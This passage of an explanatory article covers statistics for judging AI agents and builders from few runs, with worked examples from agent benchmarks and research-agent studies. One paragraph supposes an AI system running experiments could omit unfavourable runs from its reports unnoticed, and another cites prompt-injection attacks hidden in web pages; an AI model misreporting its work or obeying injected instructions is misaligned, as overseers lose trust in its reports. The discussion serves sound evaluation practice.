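| Bhutani and colleagues | Five complete searches | The score of a new search |
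| Farahbakhsh and colleagues, main tables | Nothing, since each entry is one run | No figure given |

### How little three runs reveal

Suppose a builder's scores follow a normal distribution with a true SD of $\sigma$, and that $n$ runs have an observed SD of $s$. Then $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for sums of squared random deviations. With three runs, the probability that this quantity exceeds $x$ is $e^{-x/2}$, so it lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of experiments. Solving for $\sigma$ gives

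$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{7.38}}=0.52\,s\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{2}{0.0506}}=6.3\,s$$

The true SD could therefore be half the observed one or six times as large.

The 95% interval for the builder's mean score is

$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t$ is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in $s$. It is 1.96 for a very large number of runs but 4.30 for three, which gives $4.30/\sqrt3$, or about 2.5 SDs on either side. The table shows how both intervals shrink with more runs. The last column concerns complete failures and gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at the 95% level, with having seen none.

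| Runs | True SD, as a multiple of the observed SD | Margin on the mean, in observed SDs | Possible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | ±2.5 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | ±1.2 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | ±0.72 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | ±0.47 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.2 | ±0.28 | 6% |

Going from three runs to five halves the margin on the mean, so the fourth and fifth runs are unusually good value.

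In the Meta-Agent Challenge, for example, the three software-repair agents that Opus 4.6 built had a mean score of 0.443 and a standard deviation of 0.201. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −0.06 to 0.94, which covers nearly the whole scale and extends below zero, the lowest possible score.

Planning a comparison between two builders takes a similar calculation. If each has $n$ runs and an SD of $\sigma$, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A conventional test at the 5% level calls the difference real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference $d$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Setting $d=2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

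$$n=\frac{2\times2.80^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

which is the rule used for the flight-delay study, before rounding 15.7 up to 16. With an SD of 0.2 and a true difference of 0.1, each builder needs about 63 runs. With three runs each, a standard test reaches 80% power only if the true difference is about 3.1 SDs, or 0.6 on a scale that ends at 1.

Bjarnason and colleagues published the number of runs needed to detect improvements of different sizes in finished agents, which vary much less than repeated builds. With a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5 percentage points, the median in their experiments, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes eight runs with the smallest SD they saw, 0.7 points, and 51 with the largest, 1.8 points. For differences of 10 points, they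 recommend a single run in most cases. That works only if the SD is already known from other experiments, since it can't be estimated from a single run.

These numbers don't apply to builders. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the typical standard deviation across three software-repair builds was 13.6 points, so detecting a 5-point difference between two such builders would take about 117 builds from each. Each build can take up to 24 hours, so few laboratories would attempt that.

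### When some runs fail completely

The formulas assume that scores cluster symmetrically around a mean, which isn't true of a builder that sometimes delivers a useless agent. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of scoring about 0.60, with an SD of 0.02, and a 20% chance of scoring zero. The true mean is 0.48. In 51% of three-run experiments, no run fails. The experimenter then sees three scores near 0.60, calculates a margin of about 0.05, and reports an interval that excludes the true mean. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean in only about half of experiments.

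If one of the three runs does fail, the interval becomes so wide that it extends far outside the scale. The normal approximation therefore gives an interval that is too narrow when no run fails and nearly useless when one does. Bjarnason and colleagues checked their own scores for normality and found no clear departure in 11 of 12 groups. But with only ten scores per group, such a check can miss large departures, and each score averages 500 separate repairs, which makes a normal distribution much more likely than for single builds.

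Reporting the failure rate separately from the scores of successful runs solves part of the problem, but many runs are still necessary if failures are rare. Comparing ranks also avoids the normality assumption, but three runs per builder are too few for a two-sided rank test to reach the 5% level. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these, every score in one group beats every score in the other. If the builders are equal, a separation this complete therefore has a 10% chance of occurring. The chance falls to 2.9% with four runs each and 0.8% with five.

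### Which summary answers which question

One of MetaShare's tasks is to read the notes to a company's accounts and rate 15 kinds of audit risk as high, medium or none. The baseline's five searches produced agents with accuracies between 0.445 and 0.456. MetaShare's five produced agents with accuracies of 0.512, 0.544, 0.550, 0.553 and 0.560. Different people would want different summaries of these five scores:

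| Summary | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | What do many runs average? | 0.544 |
| Median | What score does the middle run reach? | 0.550 |
| Best-of-2 | What does the better of two runs score on average? | 0.554 |
| Pass@2 | How often does at least one of two runs reach 0.550? | 90% |
| Pass^2 | How often do both of two runs reach 0.550? | 30% |

For best-of-k, put the $n$ scores in ascending order, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(n)}$. The average over all possible groups of $k$ runs is

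$$\text{best-of-}k=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,x_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the share of groups in which $x_{(i)}$ is the highest score. A user gets this result only if they can pick the best agent without the test answers, so the formula usually gives an upper limit on what repeated runs achieve in practice.

The median can hide failures. If the two lowest-scoring searches had scored zero, the median would still be 0.550, but the mean would fall to 0.333. A company that plans to run the search once should know about the risk of a failed run.

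The formula for pass@k given at the start also counts groups. With $c$ successes in $m$ runs, $\binom{m-c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$ is the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain only failures. Calculating $1-0.4^2$ from the success rate of 60% gives 84% instead of 90%. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, especially when there are few runs. The correct formula needs at least $k$ runs, so three runs cannot give pass@5 without further assumptions.

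An experimenter with many tasks has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of software repairs in an average attempt. Its pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the share solved in all five, was 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, these figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

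Repeated runs can also show that two systems differ even when neither is of much use. All five MetaShare agents beat all five baseline agents, so the audit-risk improvement is very unlikely to be luck. But 675 of the 910 test labels are "none", so a program that always gave that answer would score 74%. Bhutani and colleagues note that such a program would give no useful information about risk, and they also report an error measure and the accuracy for each kind of risk.

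The number of generations (attempted changes) a system takes to reach its best agent can be a misleading measure of speed, because a search that gets stuck early also reaches its best agent early. MetaShare reached its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer generations than the baseline. Its final scores were at least as good as the baseline's, so it probably did improve faster, but users can't tell from the ratio how long either system takes to reach a given score.

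Farahbakhsh and colleagues avoid this problem on one task by comparing systems at several levels of spending. The task is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. At $25, OpenEvolve's best program took 1,248 cycles and ShinkaEvolve's took 1,344. At $118, ShinkaEvolve was ahead, with 1,156 cycles to OpenEvolve's 1,174. A table with only one budget would have shown only one of these rankings. However, each figure still comes from a single run.

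### The cost of repeating a build

Repeated runs are expensive. One AgentDiscover run costs between $10 and $200 in model use on the tasks with a stated budget, and running every task five times would cost about five times as much. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is a problem, particularly for universities, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. That may be true for the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a laboratory that can't afford more runs. Several experimental designs provide more information for the same budget.

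**Fewer tasks with more runs.** Suppose two builders attempt the same $T$ tasks with $n$ runs each, and the SD between runs is about $\sigma$ on every task. The difference between their averages on those tasks has a variance of

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{Tn}$$

Two runs on each of 20 tasks give as precise a comparison of the builders as one run on each of 40, because precision depends only on the total number of runs. Repeating tasks also shows how much results vary between runs of the same task. But 20 tasks represent a field less well than 40, which is why Ji and colleagues found new tasks more useful than repeats for estimating a model's general success rate. A sensible compromise is to run every task once and repeat a subset chosen in advance.

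Three runs give a very poor estimate of one builder's SD, but pooling the variances of several builders can give a much better one. If nine builders have three runs each and their true SDs are equal, the pooled estimate has 18 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the true SD then runs from 0.76 to 1.5 times the estimate, which is about as good as 20 runs of one builder. For software repair in the Meta-Agent Challenge, the pooled SD is about 0.15, and using it would reduce the margin on Opus 4.6's mean from 0.50 to 0.18.

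Pooling assumes equal SDs, which is clearly wrong for some of those nine builders, since MiniMax-M2.7 scored almost zero every time. It works best among builders with similar average scores and similar kinds of failure. Even two runs per configuration are useful for pooling. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two scores of configuration $i$, then $\sqrt{\sum d_i^2/(2G)}$ estimates the common SD from $G$ configurations.

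**Paired designs.** When two conditions share much of their history, part of the luck cancels out. If the scores in a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs needed is

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{d^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the 63 runs per builder in the earlier example become 16 pairs.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues used this idea to test a second AI model that reads the search agent's records and writes advice for it. They ran a database-scheduling task five times without advice and copied each run's files and database at three points, which gave 15 pairs of original and copy. The copy received advice once, and the original continued without it. After two more rounds, the copy's best score was better than the original's in ten pairs, worse in three and equal in two. Leaving out the ties, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 5% of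 the time if the pairs were independent. They aren't fully independent, because each run supplied three pairs, so the evidence is moderate. Because the advice came in the middle of a run, the experiment also can't show how much advice would help from the start.

Using the same random seeds is a weaker form of pairing. Bhutani and colleagues reused the same five run configurations when they removed parts of their system, and they describe the comparisons as paired. But they explain that a seed can't reproduce the output of a commercial model. Once two searches produce different code, the selection in each is also among different agents. The correlation within these pairs may therefore be small, and an experimenter should measure it before relying on pairing to reduce the number of runs.

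A small model, a shorter time limit or a smaller task can make dozens of repeats affordable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used the inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare one search agent with four working in parallel, running each setting five times. The four agents were faster but showed no clear advantage at the same cost. With five runs per setting, a difference must be about two standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the comparison could have missed a considerable advantage.

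The larger problem is that results from a scaled-down experiment may not apply to the full-size version. A weak model may fail in ways that a strong one doesn't, and in the flight-delay study, the gain from a larger model was nearly three times as large in one harness as in another. A few full-size runs can show whether the scaled-down experiment gives roughly the right average and spread, but they can't confirm a small difference between builders.

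### Runs that a report leaves out

Selecting which runs to report can undo the benefit of repeating them. If an experimenter runs a builder five times and reports only the best score, that score overstates the mean by about 1.2 SDs on average, or 0.23 if the SD is 0.2. Five independent tests of a change that has no effect have a 23% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level.

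Reporting a selected run can mislead a hurried reader even when the selection is disclosed. Bhutani and colleagues use their median when comparing MetaShare with GEA in the text, but their progress graph shows the best of MetaShare's five runs beside a single run of GEA, as the caption explains. Showing all five runs would have made the comparison easier to judge.

Results are harder to interpret when runs are grouped by what happened in them. On a larger coding benchmark, MetaShare could switch the agent it was improving to a different language model. Five runs of the full system reached a median of 0.45, and the switch accounts for much of the gain. Another five runs, in which the agent kept its original model, reached 0.34, against 0.28 for the baseline. The experimenters neither forced nor blocked the switch in this second group, but selected the runs because it had not occurred. The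 group is useful for comparing searches that use the same model, but predicting a new run also requires knowing how often the switch occurs.

Rounding and averaging can hide errors that raw counts would expose. Li and colleagues tested whether written advice from experts helps GPT-5.4 on ORAgentBench. They did one complete run per condition and caution that the results are only descriptive. The benchmark appears to have 32 easy tasks, based on its other pass rates. On these tasks, the reported pass rate with expert advice is 59.81%, but 19 passes would give 59.38% and 20 would give 62.50%. Either the figure is wrong or the calculation differed from the description, and a list of passed tasks would show which.

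An AI system that runs experiments and writes up the results could also leave out unfavourable runs, perhaps without any person noticing. In AgentDiscover, a server scores every program that the agent submits and stores the result, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent reports. But the agent also experiments in its own workspace before submitting anything, and those trials enter the database only if the agent records them. A complete record would have to come from the software that executes the agent's commands.

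### A reporting checklist

A reader can check most of these points if a report includes the following:

- **Runs started, failed and discarded.** Give the number of each, with the reason for every exclusion and the score, if any, that a failed run received.
- **Every final score.** A list of five numbers takes less space than a graph and lets readers calculate whichever summary they need.
- **Budget.** State the limits on time, money, tokens and evaluations, and what each run actually used. MetaShare used 0.6 times as many tokens as its baseline on one task and 2.4 times as many on another.
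- **Versions.** Name the model, harness, instructions and scoring program, with dates for hosted models. AgentDiscover scored 0.93 on a signal-processing task with the original scoring program and 0.79 with a version that closed a loophole.
- **Selection rule.** Explain how the builder chose its final artifact, how the experimenters chose which runs to report, and whether they fixed both rules before seeing the test scores.
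- **Scorings per artifact.** Say how often each finished artifact took the test, and whether the figure after a plus-minus sign covers questions, repeated scorings or complete builds.

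## What a single attempt shows about an AI research agent's ability

The flight-delay study ran each builder 52 times, but an agent that spends six days and thousands of dollars on a research question may get only one run. People then use that one result to claim that the agent "can" or "can't" do research. "Can" may mean that it has succeeded once or that it usually succeeds, while "can't" means that every future attempt will fail.

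### How far one result goes

Suppose an agent has the same probability $p$ of succeeding at a task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. If $p$ were below 5%, a single attempt would succeed less than one time in 20. One success is therefore evidence, at the 95% level, that $p$ is above 5%. By the same reasoning, one failure shows only that $p$ is below 95%. If all of $n$ attempts end the same way, the limits are

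$$p\ge 0.05^{1/n}\ \text{ if all succeed}\qquad\qquad p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\ \text{ if all fail}$$

| Attempts | If all succeed, the success rate is above | If all fail, the success rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

A single genuine success proves that the agent can do the task at least once. Showing that it succeeds more than half the time takes at least five successes in a row. No number of failures proves that it can't do the task. After 59 failures, the success rate could still be 4%, in which case 100 more attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

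Repeated attempts may not be independent, and their conditions may not stay the same. Suppose an agent normally succeeds half of the time, but there is a 20% chance that the experimenters have given it a faulty tool that ruins every attempt. Ten failures in a row would then happen about 20% of the time, rather than the 0.1% expected if each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success. Such a streak would nearly always mean that the tool was faulty, and ten more attempts with the same tool would add almost no information. The model, instructions and budget also have to stay the same, because a failure with $300 to spend is weak evidence of how an attempt with $1,000 would go.

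However, a single result is more informative than the table suggests, because the table's limits allow for any success rate, while many tasks are either easy for an agent or far too hard. In the repeated UNSATZ tasks, a first success by the two leading models was a good guide to their later attempts. A first failure was a less reliable guide, and often did not mean that the model was unable to do the task.

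### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. The questions came from two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent couldn't have memorized the findings or looked them up. The researchers who wrote each paper wrote down its main research question, an agent tried to answer it, and the researchers then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers. One question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted away from the data it was given before.

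The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, credits for graphics processors and full web access. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the tabular paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

If we count these results only as two failures, they put the average success rate below 78%. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators, whose median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%. If that estimate were right for each paper, both would still fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections alone are little reason to revise it.

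The scores are more informative than a pass or fail, since both papers fell far short of the standard. The agents' logs are more informative still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's own summary of the study, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on them. The agent on the personas question had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from a quick test of the first method, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent on the tabular question rejected six approaches within fourteen hours after small experiments, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no good detector of this kind exists. Both agents repeatedly asked an AI reviewer for feedback, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both ended with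 more than half of their model budget unspent.

A reader could not tell from the scores alone whether the agents had poor ideas, crashed or ran out of money. The logs rule out crashes and lack of money. The agents repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and needed help with only one fault, a bug in OpenClaw. The two runs therefore prove that an agent can do the engineering for a research project, which nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it had doubted. But they also show how the research itself went wrong, in much the same way both times.

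The hundreds of decisions in a log are not independent observations. Fork-and-flush showed that a builder's earlier conversation can hold it back, so one early mistake may explain much of what follows in a run. Expectations can also affect what people notice when they read the logs. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that they may have more readily noticed failures that fit this view. They also disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into an early conclusion.

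To check that the harness hadn't caused the earlier result, Kirgis and colleagues ran the tabular question again with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours of its time unused. It found a dataset with real shifts, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, and it too ended with a negative finding and nothing new. Kirgis and colleagues analyzed this run themselves and report no score from the paper's authors.

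The study has five runs, including two pilots in which Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning. The pilot papers were so weak that the team didn't send them to the authors. If all five runs had the same success rate, five failures would put it below 45%, but the runs differ in model, harness, reasoning and question. The setup can matter a lot. In an earlier pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively, so even 59 failures with that combination would have shown little about how the model performs in its own harness.

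No configuration was run twice on the same question under the main conditions, so we can't tell from the study how much of each result was luck. A second Opus 4.8 run on the personas question might have tried all three methods. A very different result seems less likely from the logs, because agents in both main runs and the later check settled for weak evidence. Kirgis and colleagues write that their results suggest current models "cannot" solve open-ended questions that take weeks, but two questions are weak support for that word. They call the evidence early and plan to test more papers with newer models.

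### Two solved problems, or five

Repeated attempts are much easier to judge in mathematics, because a program can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. The agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a checker accepts only a complete and correct proof.

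In the main test, each of five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Counting every attempt, it solved five:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of the solutions | 95% interval for the success rate |
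|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 54% to 100% |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 40% to 100% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 7% to 93% |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1% to 91% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1% to 91% |

The intervals are only a rough guide, since they treat all attempts at a problem as repeats of one setup.

The score of two out of 68 estimates the success rate at $300 per problem on a list that the experimenters fixed in advance, and it allows a fair comparison between models. Five out of 68 counts the problems Astra has solved at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) excludes the extra attempts from the score but reports them because any solution is of mathematical interest and repeats give some idea of how much results vary.

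It would be natural to put the rise from two to five down to luck, with more attempts giving Astra more chances. But every solution to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. Money per attempt therefore explains at least part of the rise. If the extra attempts are a fair guide, a second run of the $300 test would probably solve the same two problems again. A smaller budget would make the score less stable. At $200, four of the six solutions to problem 74 and two of the four to problem 126 would have counted, so the score could have been anything from zero to two. (An agent that knew it had only $200 might have worked differently.)

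Even this carefully controlled score depended on a decision about the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the test was run, so the experimenters used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. At Astra's actual prices, most failed attempts cost around $550. Astra also disproved problem 1 during the main test, but that attempt cost $405 at the actual prices, and Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score.

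Success on one attempt in three probably overstates Astra's chances on problems 548 and 571, since they are in the table only because one attempt worked. Astra also made two to five attempts at each of 56 other problems, 172 in all, and solved none of them. Including the six attempts at 548 and 571, it succeeded twice in 178 attempts, or about 1% of the time. If the success rate were 1% on all 58 problems, we would expect Astra to solve one or two of them by chance. The problems surely differ in difficulty, but we can't tell from these data whether 548 and 571 are easier than the rest.

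The 172 failures are also weak evidence about any single problem, since three failures on a problem only put Astra's success rate on it below 63%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, 2026. Astra had failed to solve twelve of these in its earlier attempts. Many of the 17 solutions are in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra's failures therefore did not show that AI could not solve the problems, but the later solutions don't show that Astra would have solved them with more attempts.

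For AI results in mathematics more generally, the number of failed attempts is often unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." One success in one attempt puts the success rate above 5%, with 95% confidence. If someone makes 100 attempts and announces any success, the same calculation gives a lower limit of only 0.05%. The announcement still proves that the system can solve the problem, but it is almost no help in predicting the next attempt.

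AI-written papers raise the same difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers to conferences and report only the ones that reviewers accept. In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Even if those three papers were typical of the system's work, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

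### How developers judge research ability

AI companies have to decide whether a new model's research ability is high enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the company decided this in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI were dramatically speeding up progress. For the second condition, the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace.

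Both conditions depend on what the model does day after day, so one brilliant run among many would not meet either of them. Anthropic concluded that the model was well below the threshold, relying mainly on its staff's experience of using the model and on internal measures of the pace of research. Daily use covers far more attempts and more realistic work than any benchmark, but the published account does not give a success rate for it. Anthropic collected cases in which the model fell short of a skilled researcher, for instance by presenting guesses as facts or repeating actions that weren't working. These cases show what kinds of error occur, but without the number of successes they don't show how often.

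Anthropic used to rely more on automated tests of research tasks. The tests it listed for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 included training a language model and writing a compiler. It did not run its automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. In a newer test, CoBench, the model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. An average over many real problems is a suitable measure of this ability, because a model replacing a researcher would have to handle most of the problems that come up.

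METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where progress is easy to measure. It performed below expert level on an open-ended research task and on judging conceptual arguments. METR tentatively concluded that these abilities were not enough to fully automate AI research or drastically speed it up.

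No single rule governs how to combine repeated runs, even within one company's tests for dangerous capabilities. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the model had to predict which variants of a virus's shell would package genetic material. Each model made eight attempts under each condition. Anthropic plotted all eight results and compared their mean with the score of a specialized biology model. The mean measures typical ability well, but someone who could run the model eight times and recognize the best prediction method would get the best of the eight results. A more cautious test would therefore compare the best result with the specialized model's score.

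OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether attackers can talk the model into giving dangerous help. Astra passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$ attempts. The risk from repeated attempts can be hard to see in an average score. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages and other outside material. If each new attack had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

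### Best result or typical result

To rule out a danger, it makes sense to look at the best of many attempts, because a low success rate offers little protection if one success would do the damage and the person behind it can try again. The number of attempts in the test should reflect how many that person could make. If a success rate of 1% would be dangerous, an evaluator would need 299 failures in a row to exclude it with 95% confidence. Few evaluators could make that many attempts at a six-day task. Working thoroughly to get the best out of the model and examining its logs may be a better use of the money than a hundred identical runs.

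Looking only at the best result can also exaggerate a danger. The chance of success on the first attempt matters more if a failed attempt would alert the authorities or use up a scarce material, or if the person using the agent can't tell which result is the good one.

Forecasts of productivity call for typical results, with all the failed runs included in the cost. Suppose each run costs $c$, checking its result costs $v$, and a fraction $p$ of runs succeed. The expected cost of one success is

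$$\frac{c+v}{p}$$

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each solution on the FrontierMath test costs about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. Checking a Lean proof costs very little, so $v$, the cost of checking each attempt, hardly matters there, but it matters much more when an expert has to read a whole paper. In a hypothetical case where each run costs $3,000 and 20% of runs succeed, a success costs $15,500 if each check costs $100, and $65,000 if each check costs $10,000.

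When runs and reliable checks are cheap, a user can typically get a result close to the agent's best by running it many times. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time fails on most single attempts, but ten copies working at once have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, which a reliable checker will find. For the user, the ten copies and the checker form a single system that usually works.

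Checking and retrying helps even more in projects with many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time and one failure ruins the project, the project succeeds only 35% of the time. If each step can be checked and tried up to three times, the success rate rises to 99%. An agent with the same ability on each step can therefore be unreliable or very reliable on long projects, depending on whether anyone can check the steps.

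An unreliable checker removes much of this benefit. Suppose 5% of results are good, and the checker accepts all of those but also 10% of the bad ones. Then only about a third of the accepted results are good. Generating more results doesn't change that share, because it produces more of both kinds.

We don't yet know of a reliable checker for open-ended research. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the same objections as the human experts, which is encouraging. But the experts rejected both papers too, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would recognize a good one. Until someone tests the AI reviewers on both good and bad papers, a laboratory that ran 100 research agents would still need people to find the best result.

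### Human researchers vary too

Repeated human attempts at the same question would show how unusual the variance in these agents' results is. New Things Under the Sun, a site that reviews research on science and innovation, describes several experiments in which many teams tested the same hypothesis with the same data. Publication did not depend on the results, so the teams did not need exciting findings.

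Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About two-thirds of the teams found a statistically significant effect and a third did not, so two teams picked at random would agree about 55% of the time. Menkveld and colleagues (2021) gave 164 teams a set of European trading data. On one question about a change over time, 4% of the teams found an increase, 46% found a decrease and 50% found no significant change, so two teams picked at random would agree about 46% of the time.

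These differences can come from small, reasonable decisions. In an experiment by Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021), seven teams estimated how compulsory schooling affects teenage pregnancy, and no two built identical datasets. The records gave Ohio's compulsory schooling age as 8 in 1944 and 18 in every other year. One team treated the 8 as an error and removed it, while the others kept it. Depending on such choices and on the statistical method, compulsory schooling appeared to raise teenage pregnancy, lower it or have no effect.

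Disagreement of this kind doesn't show that humans are as erratic as AI builders, because the teams differed in training and habits and each did the analysis only once. The closest AI experiment would use one run from each of many different models. Measuring how much a single team varies would require making its members forget their first attempt and start again. This is easy with an AI agent, so we may learn far more about the consistency of AI agents than about that of humans.

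Comparisons between agents and people also need equal conditions. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that Kirgis and colleagues list among earlier tests, was designed to provide them, with automatic scoring and time limits for agents and human experts. Even then, an expert's results can vary between attempts, as an agent's can between runs, so comparing one attempt by each can mislead in the same way as comparing one build each from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Comparing the best of ten agent runs with a single human attempt would favour the agent, unless the human had as much total time.

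The comparison in Kirgis and colleagues' study, by contrast, favors the human researchers, who had worked on their questions for months and used far more computing. Their finished papers also drew on everything they had tried and abandoned along the way. The agents had six days and one run each. This fairly tests whether an agent can deliver a publishable paper in six days, but it doesn't show how often a human team would succeed under the same limits.

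Human judgments of research also vary. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. The agents' papers received scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from confident reviewers, and scores that low are less likely to be accidental than borderline ones. Kirgis and colleagues invite other experts to judge the papers, which would reduce the uncertainty about these two grades. Measuring how much the papers themselves vary would require more six-day runs on the same questions.
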